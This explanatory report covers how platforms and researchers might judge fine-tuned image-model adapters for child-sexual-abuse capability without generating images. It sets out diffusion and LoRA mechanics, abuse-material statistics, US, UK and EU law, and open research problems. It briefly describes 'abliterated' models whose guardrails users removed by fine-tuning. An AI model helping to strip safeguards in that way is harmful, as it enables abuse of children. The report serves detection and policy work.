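# Evaluating fine-tuned image-model adapters for child safety without generating images

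## What is a fine-tuned adapter, and how does an image model use it?

An adapter is a small file that specialises a large image-generating model, called the base model. The base model can draw almost anything in a general way, and the adapter steers it toward something specific, such as a painter's style, a cartoon character or one person's face. Hobbyists make many adapters and trade them on public websites. Some people make them to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

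Researchers usually find out what an image model can do by running it and looking at the pictures. They cannot test for CSAM this way, because the law in the United States and elsewhere forbids even attempting to generate it. They have therefore begun to judge adapters by examining the file itself, or the numbers inside a model running with the adapter attached, without producing a viewable image. Understanding what these methods measure requires some idea of how an image model works and which part of it an adapter changes.

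### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX are diffusion models whose weights anyone can download. (A network's weights are the stored numbers that determine what it computes.) A diffusion model learns from damaged pictures. During training a program takes an image, mixes random noise into it and has the network estimate the noise. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, write the mixing rule as

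x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is an array of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.81 the result is 0.9 times the image plus about 0.44 times the noise, and a viewer could still make out the subject. Near 0 only noise remains. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and the noise that the program really added. Once the network can do this at every noise level, a program can start from pure noise and take it away bit by bit.

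Image generation starts with a text encoder, a separate network that converts the prompt into an array of numbers. The program then creates a latent, which is a compressed representation of an image, and fills it with random Gaussian noise. Different noise leads to a different picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a latent of 16,384 numbers, which saves a great deal of computation.

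Next the denoising network takes in the latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and puts out an estimate of the noise. The program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in, usually for a few dozen rounds. In the set-up that Yuan and colleagues describe, the network makes two estimates in each round, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

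estimate = ε(∅) + η · (ε(prompt) − ε(∅))

When the guidance scale η is above 1, pictures follow the prompt more closely but are somewhat less varied. After the last round of denoising, a decoder turns the clean latent, which is an array of numbers, into pixels. A program can therefore run the denoising, record what happens inside the network, and stop before the decoder creates an image.

The prompt influences the latent through cross-attention. The network computes a query, Q, for each position in the latent, and a key, K, and a value, V, for each piece of the prompt. It compares every query with every key by computing softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the length of each query and key vector. This gives each position a set of weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to take a weighted average of the values. For example, a position that is becoming part of a dog's ear gives a large weight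 to the word "dog" and very little to "beach".

Denoising networks come in two main designs. A U-Net, used in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, shrinks the latent to a coarse grid through a series of layers and then expands it again, with direct links between layers of matching size. FLUX uses a transformer, which divides the latent into patches and passes them all through a long stack of similar attention blocks. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of judging adapters on all three models and reports that they range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters.

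In both designs, each layer receives an array of numbers, multiplies it by the layer's weights, transforms the result and passes it on. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They change with every prompt and every draw of noise, while the weights stay fixed. Anyone with the model on their own computer can record the activations at any layer. Suriyakumar and colleagues, for instance, recorded them in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net, where the grid is coarsest.

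### What a LoRA adds

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, more specific set of images. Done in full, it changes every weight and leaves its maker with a second model as big as the first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind nearly all the adapters that people share, leaves the base weights alone and learns an addition to them. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

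W' = W + BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and whoever trains the adapter picks it.

A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix W has 1,000,000 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 8,000 entries each, so the update takes 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. The product BA is still a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, but its rank is at most 8. When an input x reaches the layer, the adapted output is Wx + B(Ax). A reduces the 1,000 input numbers to eight, and B maps those eight back to 1,000. The adapter can therefore shift the layer's output along at most eight directions, whatever the input. This is enough to reproduce a style or a face, and it also makes the adapter's effect on each layer fairly compact to study.

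An adapter file is mostly a list of such pairs, one B and one A for each matrix that it alters. Yuan and colleagues write that makers of image adapters commonly apply LoRA to all the attention layers, including the cross-attention layers, where the prompt comes in. To use the file, a user has to load the base model it was made for, and the software then adds each BA to the matching W. This helps evaluators, because anyone who can run the adapter also has the unmodified base model to compare it with.

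For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 adapter at about 25 MB and the full model at about 5 GB, two hundred times as much. A 25 MB file downloads in seconds and fits in an ordinary message. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation with legal permission to view and assess abuse imagery, works to get that imagery removed from the internet. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that people can copy a LoRA, reuse it and run it entirely offline. Once they have downloaded it, they no longer need the site it came from, and deleting the original upload doesn't remove their copies.

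That makes hosting platforms, the sites where users upload and download models and adapters, important. Civitai, Hugging Face and SeaArt are among the best known, and users on Civitai alone have trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a month. A platform receives the file before the public does, so it may be the last outside party able to examine an adapter before copies spread. It has to do this without knowing which images the adapter was trained on, and often without knowing which words trigger its effect.

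### Child sexual abuse material and its scale

CSAM is imagery that depicts the sexual abuse of children, including sexualised nude images. The Internet Watch Foundation uses the term AI CSAM for such images or videos when they are made entirely with generative AI or with its assistance, so the term covers altered photographs of real children as well as wholly synthetic scenes. The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that British law treats an AI image that is indistinguishable from a photograph the same way as a photograph. Cartoon-like images are a separate class of prohibited material. Both classes are illegal in the United Kingdom, but not in every country or even in every member state of the European Union.

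*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, the latest period counted, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's own data page gives a slightly higher figure for 2025 of 4,586, which was 1% of all the abuse images it recorded that year. Including videos, the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated items in 2025, of which 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

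The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that that combined total grew by 14%. This implies that there were around 7,000 items in 2024, almost all of them still images, and that still images fell in 2025 while videos rose sharply. The 40% jump in 2026 is therefore measured against a low year, although 6,310 in six months is also a faster pace than in 2024. All these numbers cover only what one hotline's analysts found and assessed, and the amount that exists is surely larger.

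The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse, instead counts reports to its CyberTipline, which US companies must use when they become aware of suspected CSAM on their services. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Two totals are in circulation for 2025, 1.5 million and 400,000, and one company accounts for the difference.

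NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (31 March 2026) gave the figure of 1.5 million but cautioned that 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, these concerned possible CSAM in training data. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, so the reports were linked to AI by the files' intended use, not by how they were made. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cited a Bloomberg report that Amazon's scans had matched known CSAM of real victims.

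People at Amazon then reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 of 1,098,047 reports as CSAM. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 as false alarms. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page of running totals, at first listed the 1.5 million, but NCMEC has since changed the entry for 2025 to "more than 400,000", roughly the total without the withdrawn reports.

The number to use is 400,000, but it covers several kinds of report. More than 200,000 reports show a connection with AI but contain too little information to tell what anyone did with it. In more than 145,000, a user put an existing CSAM file through an AI tool without a text prompt. More than 30,000 concern attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt, and more than 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI CSAM. About 12,000 concern CSAM found in training data, and about 3,000 involve other uses, such as exploitation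 by chat.

The sixfold rise in reports since 2024 therefore doesn't measure the rise in AI-generated images. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite the older count of 67,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM, but NCMEC was counting a broader category. NCMEC's staff have classed more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 through 2025 as AI-generated, which is a closer measure of the imagery itself. The companies that submitted those files had marked only about 11,000 of them as AI-generated. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified children who were directly victimised by such material over 2024 and 2025.

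None of these counts separates images made with an adapter from images made with a base model alone or a commercial app. The IWF says LoRA is driving the rapid spread of AI CSAM, and its analysts see LoRA files in circulation, but any estimate of the share of images made with adapters would be a guess.

### How to read a detector's results

A detector of harmful adapters typically gives each file a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags the file. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

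| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful adapters that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged adapters that are actually harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%, so more than two in three flagged adapters are harmless.

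Precision is low even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of harmless files, because harmless files outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. In a laboratory test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless adapters, the same detector would flag 90 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 98%, with the same recall and false positive rate as before. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the tested files were harmful.

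Lowering the threshold catches more harmful adapters but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When harmful adapters are rare, even a classifier with a high AUROC can flag too many harmless ones for its results to be usable.

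Amazon's scan is a real example of this. Its precision was only 0.4%, even though its false positive rate was low. The company checked billions of files, so 1,093,671 false alarms amount to a false positive rate of about 0.1% at most.

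## Why can an evaluator not generate the images and look at them?

An evaluator can check in a few minutes whether an adapter specialises in a painter's style by prompting the model and looking at the images. When the suspected specialty is child sexual abuse, the evaluator would create new CSAM if the test succeeded. A safety motive does not generally excuse this. European lawmakers have begun to introduce exceptions for authorised testing, but these are narrow and partly unfinished.

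### Who may hold, train on or generate CSAM

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises what four groups may do, mostly from the standpoint of US law. The paper comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
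| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file that lets a company recognise a known image without keeping a copy. The exceptions for developers are narrow. In certain cases, a company may turn CSAM detected on its own service into embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the images, and train a detector on those. It would need a partnership with a hotline or the police to work with the images directly.

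Hotlines such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation are allowed to hold the material, and they can give other organisations limited, secure access to it for building detection tools. But according to Kale and colleagues, they are not allowed to test whether a generative model can produce CSAM. So even the analysts with the most practice at recognising abuse imagery cannot check a suspicious adapter by generating images with it.

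That leaves law enforcement, who may both generate and examine the images. But Kale and colleagues warn that police may lack the budget or technical skill. Besides, their main work is finding victims and offenders.

According to Kale and colleagues, AI companies that describe their practice either test a proxy, which is a lawful concept that stands in for the forbidden one, or do no testing of this kind. A proxy test can show that a model combines two harmless ideas, but evaluators can only infer from it whether the model would also combine the ideas of concern.

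The table compresses a lot of law into one-word answers, and the details differ by country.

### United States

Two sets of federal provisions matter most. Section 1466A of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2003, makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or receive an obscene depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It also covers attempts, and the minor need not exist. Sections 2252A and 2256 cover what the statute calls child pornography, which need not be obscene. This includes images made with a real child, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child.

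Neither set of provisions has an exception for safety testing. In the MIT article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe describes generating CSAM as illegal in the United States "regardless of intent". That is slightly too broad, because the statutes punish only people who act knowingly, but a tester who writes a prompt to see whether a model will produce CSAM knows that it may. If the model refuses, the tester could reasonably argue that hoping for a refusal is not the same as attempting the crime, but few researchers would want to risk being prosecuted and having to rely on that argument.

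Under section 1466A, a "visual depiction" includes photographs, films, videos and computer-generated pictures. It also includes undeveloped film, and data stored on a disk or by other electronic means that can be converted into a visual image. Section 2256 also covers transmitted data that can be converted into a visual image, even if nobody stored it in a permanent format. Generated outputs therefore still meet the definition if an evaluator saves them without opening them or has a program inspect them. A latent is also stored data that a decoder can convert into a picture, so the definition is relevant to methods that run a model and stop before decoding.

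Section 1466A has a narrow defence for people who end up with such images by accident. It covers anyone who possessed fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It applies only to possession, so it would not help someone who set out to generate the images.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge in a prosecution under this section. Prosecutors in Wisconsin had charged Steven Anderegg with using Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of children, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three, and the government appealed. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) held for the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit that the ban on possession was unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg. The ruling protects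 only the possession, in one's own home, of obscene images that depict no real child, although some readers took it to have legalised AI-generated CSAM.

The result follows from four older Supreme Court cases, which the full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), takes in turn:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.
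- *New York v. Ferber* (1982) placed sexual images of real children outside the First Amendment, whether or not they are obscene, because making and circulating them harms the children.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to punish possession of such images even at home, again to protect the children in them.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on virtual images that involved no real child and did not have to be obscene.

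Anderegg's images fell between these cases because they were allegedly obscene, but the government conceded that they showed no actual child. The government argued that such images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real CSAM and make real victims harder to identify. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and the appeals judges considered themselves bound by that decision, although they had "some misgivings" because image generators have advanced so much.

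The ruling changes almost nothing for someone who tests models. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, and generating an image is production. Federal prosecutors do bring production charges over AI images. The Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* reports that in June 2026, two months before the ruling, a jury convicted a man whose offences included using AI to produce obscene images. The protection also applies only in the home, and most evaluators work in a laboratory or an office, or on rented servers. Sending the results to a colleague would be distribution.

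Many of the adapters that most need testing would also fall outside the ruling, because the court limited it to images that don't depict identifiable children. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models made in the likeness of 128 named victims of abuse, and pictures from such models do depict identifiable children.

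The decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Even a tester working alone at home in Milwaukee, on an adapter with no connection to any real child, could still be prosecuted for making the images, although the ruling would allow the tester to keep them.

The Supreme Court may revisit the question. Lee wrote a separate opinion, which one of the other two judges joined, asking for guidance on virtual CSAM. He noted that researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones to train on. The government had not raised this point. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. A new decision could make home possession punishable again, but it would be unlikely to help testers, whose difficulty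 is with producing the images.

### United Kingdom

Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British law has no equivalent of *Stanley*. Possessing AI-generated CSAM is a crime in Britain even at home. The main statute, the Protection of Children Act 1978, calls photograph-like images "pseudo-photographs". Like the American statutes, it treats stored data that can be converted into such an image as an image itself.

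The British government evidently does not regard an adapter file as data of this kind, even though a computer can use it to make pictures. Its factsheet of May 2026 describes models fine-tuned to produce CSAM as "not currently illegal", which could not be true if the law already treated the files as images.

Parliament has now passed an offence aimed at the models. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it will be a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator, the Act's term for a "thing" for creating CSAM or facilitating its creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

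A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". An adapter cannot generate images without its base model, but the offence's wording on facilitation makes it hard to argue that an adapter falls outside it. The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the thing for, so it does not target general-purpose base models that users can misuse. According to the government's factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

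None of this was in force on 25 August 2026, the last date for which the official record is clear. The government's legislation website still marked the image-generator sections as "prospective" that day. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April, but section 255 leaves the start date of the new offence to ministers. The Secretary of State decides for England and Wales, and the devolved authorities decide for Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own versions. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a first set of regulations brought only some provisions into force on 29 June.

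Once the offence comes into force, it will affect even evaluators who never produce an image, because inspecting an adapter's weights requires a copy of the file, and possessing the file can be an offence. One of the Act's defences covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and is not limited to the police. Others cover the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom and people who assist it in its online safety work. A hotline or platform screening adapters for abuse would seem to have a good case under the crime-prevention defence, though it would have to prove its purpose in court.

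A hosting platform also commits no offence by storing an image-generator that a user uploaded if it did not know about the file and promptly removes it or disables access once it does.

These defences apply only to the new offence. They make it easier to hold and study a harmful adapter, but they do not permit anyone to run it to create images, which the older law on CSAM still governs. The government took a separate power to cover image creation.

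### European Union

*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, describes a prohibition that Regulation 2026/1744 added to the EU's AI Act as Article 5(1)(bb). It has applied directly in all 27 member states since 2 December 2026. Providers may not offer an AI system specifically intended to generate or manipulate CSAM. They also may not offer a system that lacks adequate safeguards if CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. A further rule prohibits anyone from intentionally using an AI system to generate or manipulate such material.

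The prohibition uses the definition of the material in a 2011 directive. That definition includes "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, so it does not require a real victim.

The rule on intentional use fits a prompting test fairly closely, because an evaluator who asks a model for CSAM to see whether it complies is intentionally using the system to generate it. According to INHOPE, however, the law gives a limited defence to people who do not act "without right" under national law, which can cover authorised testing and certain criminal investigations. A laboratory in one member state may therefore be able to get permission for a test that would be illegal in another, and a company that works across the EU has to check each country's rules.

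At the same time, the rules for providers increase the need for testing. A company can hardly judge whether CSAM is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its system without evidence of what the system can do. Companies would usually get that evidence by prompting the system, but where national law does not authorise this, they have to rely on proxies, their knowledge of the training data, or methods that produce no image.

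It is less clear how the prohibition applies to adapters. Since an adapter works only with a base model, a regulator would have to decide whether the file alone counts as an AI system. The phrase "without significant technical modification" is also hard to apply to base models, because loading an adapter takes an ordinary user a few clicks but can greatly change what the model produces. If this does not count as a significant modification, the provider of the base model may be responsible for what foreseeable adapters enable. INHOPE's account does not settle either question.

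The EU is also revising the 2011 directive, which sets out what member states must make a crime. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a text that covers AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. At the start of December the text still needed formal adoption, after which member states would have to write it into national law.

### Proposals to let some people test

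Britain has the most developed scheme for lawful testing. In November 2025 the government tabled amendments to what was then the Crime and Policing Bill, which Hanson (2025) presented to the House of Lords in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The amendments let the Secretary of State authorise particular people or organisations to test technology for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers would then have a defence to the offences their testing would otherwise involve.

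According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), authorised testers could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether a technology could create it regardless of its purpose. The power therefore covers ordinary base models as well as suspicious adapters. The government could attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover its costs. It could also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

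The defence is now in the Act, but it depends on regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. A tester cannot rely on it until those regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. The May 2026 factsheet describes the defence as a power to permit testing and does not describe a working scheme.

The argument for the scheme is mostly practical. The Home Office wrote that companies are currently "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test a model for this material. As a result, developers cannot tell when a safeguard has failed or confirm that a repair has worked. In the Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), a speaker for the amendments said testing would let companies find weaknesses and prevent harmful outputs by design. Kale and colleagues similarly ask policymakers for secure, limited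 evaluation by vetted institutions, but they leave the details to future work.

Direct testing by a few authorised laboratories could also help image-free methods. Measuring how accurately a detector identifies harmful adapters from their weights requires a set of adapters whose abilities are already known. The laboratories could test these adapters and share the labels, which everyone else could use without seeing an image.

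Critics worry that a broad exemption for research would give offenders an excuse when the police find images on their computers. Authorising named testers largely avoids this, but the Home Office acknowledged that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, so it wanted the option of a criminal penalty. Critics also object that the tests would create new illegal images, which the laboratory would have to secure and destroy.

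The other complaint is that the scheme requires too little of companies. In a Lords debate in March 2026, a peer called the measure "permission, not obligation" and supported an amendment that would have made risk assessment mandatory and required companies to deal with the risks they found within 14 days (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*). Under the scheme, a company that would rather not know what its model can produce can decline to apply for authorisation. This is a fair criticism of the scheme as a safety policy, but it doesn't justify keeping testing illegal for companies that do want to know.

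A harder objection is that when an adapter reproduces the likeness of an abused child, testing it by generating images means creating new abuse images of that child. A licence would protect the tester from prosecution but could not provide the child's consent. The adapter's origin may already show what it is for, so it's hard to see what a generated image would add that could justify this. Authorised generation makes more sense for base models and for adapters whose purpose is unclear, although the evaluator may still not know whose face will appear.

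Authorised bodies also could not test every adapter. There will be few of them, and they will have to keep their testing areas secure, while users publish hundreds of thousands of adapters. These bodies could examine important base models and selected adapters, but a platform would still need a quick, lawful way to decide which of its files need attention.

### Harm to the people who look

Even if every country authorised testing, somebody would still have to look at the results. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of exposure to CSAM, citing 2023 research by Spence and colleagues on content moderators, who view abusive material so that platforms can remove it. Zewe also writes that repeatedly generating such images can harm evaluators psychologically, but gives no measurements. The evidence therefore comes from related occupations and doesn't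 show how often people who test image models are harmed. Some of them probably would be, since they would be looking at much the same material.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is at least as severe as other such material. UK analysts put the most severe imagery, such as penetrative or sadistic abuse, in Category A. According to the government's factsheet, 65% of the AI-generated videos and 33% of the AI-generated images assessed in 2025 were in this category.

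Routine testing would also produce many abuse images. Suppose a platform receives 200,000 adapters in a month, 1% of them are harmful, and evaluators make ten pictures with each adapter (all three numbers are invented). The harmful adapters could produce 20,000 abuse images a month, about two and a half times the number of AI-generated items the Internet Watch Foundation found in all of 2025. A classifier could sort the pictures first, but people would have to check its decisions before the platform banned a user or called the police, as Amazon's reviewers had to check the matches from its scan.

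Kale and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Das, Dang and Lease, who found that moderators saw less harmful content when software blurred the images and let them reveal only what they needed. But Kale and colleagues also count the psychological demands of adversarial testing itself as a risk. Blurring doesn't remove those demands, because a person who tests a model by prompting still has to repeatedly imagine what an offender would want and put it into words.

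## What have position papers asked researchers to solve?

A position paper argues that a field should change what it works on, usually without supplying a finished method. Kale and colleagues published the fullest one on AI-generated CSAM at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that standard AI safety methods assume researchers can obtain the relevant data, test a model freely and find out how its safeguards work. Child safety researchers mostly cannot do any of these things. The paper lists 15 open problems that result, including four about how to assess models and their safeguards.

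### From the 2023 report to Safety by Design

This line of work began with a joint project of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) examined what had enabled people to produce CSAM with openly shared image models, and what might limit the harm. Thorn's later case study, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), reported that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the CSAM files in a sample of communities dedicated to child sexual abuse in June 2023. A follow-up analysis found a share of about 1%, but 82.8% of the AI images looked photorealistic, up from 66%. Offenders were also fine-tuning open models on pictures of existing victims, sometimes with LoRAs.

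Before April 2024, Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human sent the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a comment, *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, that included an early proposal for testing without a viewable image. They suggested connecting an image model's output directly to a classifier that recognises CSAM, so that an evaluator could enter a prompt and get back a score "without an image being rendered".

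This would spare people from looking at the results, but the evaluator would still be prompting a model for CSAM, and the classifier would still have to score the model's output. Leaving out the last step may not make the test legal, because US law defines a visual depiction broadly. Thorn itself advised testers to consult a lawyer.

The same comment describes a more cautious test. An evaluator checks separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children. A model that does both well, and is good at combining concepts it learned separately, may also be able to produce CSAM. The evaluator never asks the model for anything illegal, but has to guess whether it could combine the two. Thorn acknowledged that researchers do not yet know when and how models combine concepts.

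Both ideas reappear in Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance that Thorn and All Tech Is Human wrote with several companies, including Civitai, Hugging Face and Stability AI. The guidance sorts image and video models into these categories:

- **Category 1:** the model cannot generate CSAM.
- **Category 2a:** it can do so when a user explicitly asks.
- **Category 2b:** it can do so inadvertently, without an explicit request.
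- **Category 2c:** someone has optimised it specifically for that purpose.

Under the guidance, a platform should not offer a model in category 2a or 2b for download until its developer has added safeguards, and should never host one in category 2c. An adapter trained on CSAM belongs in 2c. That category depends on what someone built the model to do, so an evaluator might be able to recognise such a model from its file. Telling 2a from 2b requires knowing how the model responds to different prompts.

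Platforms that host other people's models would need to sort many files this way. Thorn and its co-authors listed automated, scalable assessment as a "further opportunity", their label for work that was not yet practical. Until then, a platform that could not test models directly was to make developers fill in a child-safety section of the model card, a short public document describing a model, and judge the model by the answers. Someone who has trained an adapter on abuse images will lie in those answers, though the questions might teach a careful developer something.

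The guidance did not propose measuring a model's capability without prompts; even the classifier test starts with one. But in a September 2025 talk, also titled *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, Portnoff (2025) listed reliance on prompting as one of the obstacles to assessing models.

Thorn lists eleven companies that have publicly committed to the Safety by Design principles, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Civitai. Hugging Face helped write the guidance but is not on the list. The commitments on testing are modest. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, for example, commits the company to assessing models before hosting them, working with law enforcement "where possible" so that the tests are legal. Thorn (2025) announced a successor to the guidance in December, a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute that also covers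 services that host models.

### Four constraints on research

Kale and colleagues trace the difficulty to four constraints, the first of which is limited access to data. CSAM is illegal in most countries, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict the use of ordinary data about children. Researchers therefore lack the examples they would normally use to train a filter or to learn how many abuse images a model can be trained on before it reproduces the concept.

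The second problem is evaluation. Researchers usually test safeguards by red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and then compare models on a shared test set. The law rules out direct red teaming for CSAM, and no standard test set exists.

The third constraint is that offenders work together to get around safeguards, while developers typically describe their safety measures only in general terms. A single failure can also harm a child, so a safeguard that usually works may not be good enough. The last constraint is the wellbeing of the people involved, which limits methods that require a lot of human review.

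Other fields face some of these restrictions. Medical privacy law, for example, limits who may see patient records, but it doesn't stop a researcher from checking whether a model can write a fake one. Kale and colleagues argue that child safety is unusual in facing all four restrictions at once. By their count, adversaries complicate 14 of the 15 open problems, limits on evaluation complicate 10, limits on data 9, and wellbeing concerns 7.

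Eleven of the problems lie outside assessment. They include cleaning training data, stopping a model from combining dangerous concepts, making watermarks harder to remove, erasing a concept from a finished model, and making models resist harmful fine-tuning. The last of these also appears in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2025), which covers models whose weights anyone can download and is not limited to child safety.

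To make a model resist fine-tuning on some task, developers often have to train it on that task first. A laboratory can do this for many kinds of harm, but for CSAM it would need illegal images. A defence that works for other harms may therefore be unusable for CSAM unless it can be built from harmless data. Kale and colleagues refer readers to Casper's agenda for the wider risks of open models, and Stephen Casper commented on drafts of their paper, so the two papers are better read as companions than as independent assessments.

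### Four open problems in assessment

**Automated assessment.** How can a platform find out automatically whether a model can produce CSAM, or whether its training data contained any? Kale and colleagues discuss three families of technique:

- Training data extraction tries to get a model to reproduce images from its training set. Existing versions rely on prompts, so a search for CSAM would mean prompting for CSAM.
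- Data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a model's output. A platform usually has neither the training images nor, in this case, a lawful output to trace.
- Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network compute. Researchers could in principle search a model for the parts that produce a harmful behaviour.

Interpretability looks the most promising of these, but nobody had used it to audit models for CSAM when the paper appeared. Researchers often find the relevant parts of a network by first making it produce the behaviour. Even searching for models trained on CSAM to test a method could put a researcher at legal risk. Video models have received hardly any attention.

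A narrower problem is to identify models and services optimised for CSAM or for "nudifying" pictures of clothed people. The paper's heading calls these models "abliterated", meaning that users have removed their safety guardrails by fine-tuning. Platforms can already compare an uploaded file's cryptographic hash with a list of known harmful models. A match is strong evidence, but this method detects only exact copies. Adding new models to the list can also require visiting hidden websites dedicated to child abuse, which carries legal and psychological risks.

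Two other techniques compare models. Fingerprinting compares a suspicious model's outputs with those of the original it may derive from, but that original is often hard to identify. Model diffing compares the internal workings of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers have done little of this with image models, especially with LoRAs.

Adapters should be easier to compare than most fine-tuned models, because the base model is always available and the adapter file contains the difference in weights. Interpreting that difference is the hard part.

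**Standardised assessment.** Comparing results across companies requires a common test, and outsiders need some assurance that a product deadline did not influence the outcome. External red teaming and public benchmarks serve this purpose for other risks. However, Kale and colleagues cite research by Ren and colleagues, who found that safety benchmarks can end up measuring a model's general capability. Tests for images and video are also less developed than tests for text. Offenders keep finding new methods, so a fixed benchmark soon goes out of date. Publishing a benchmark made of prompts would also show offenders which requests are worth trying.

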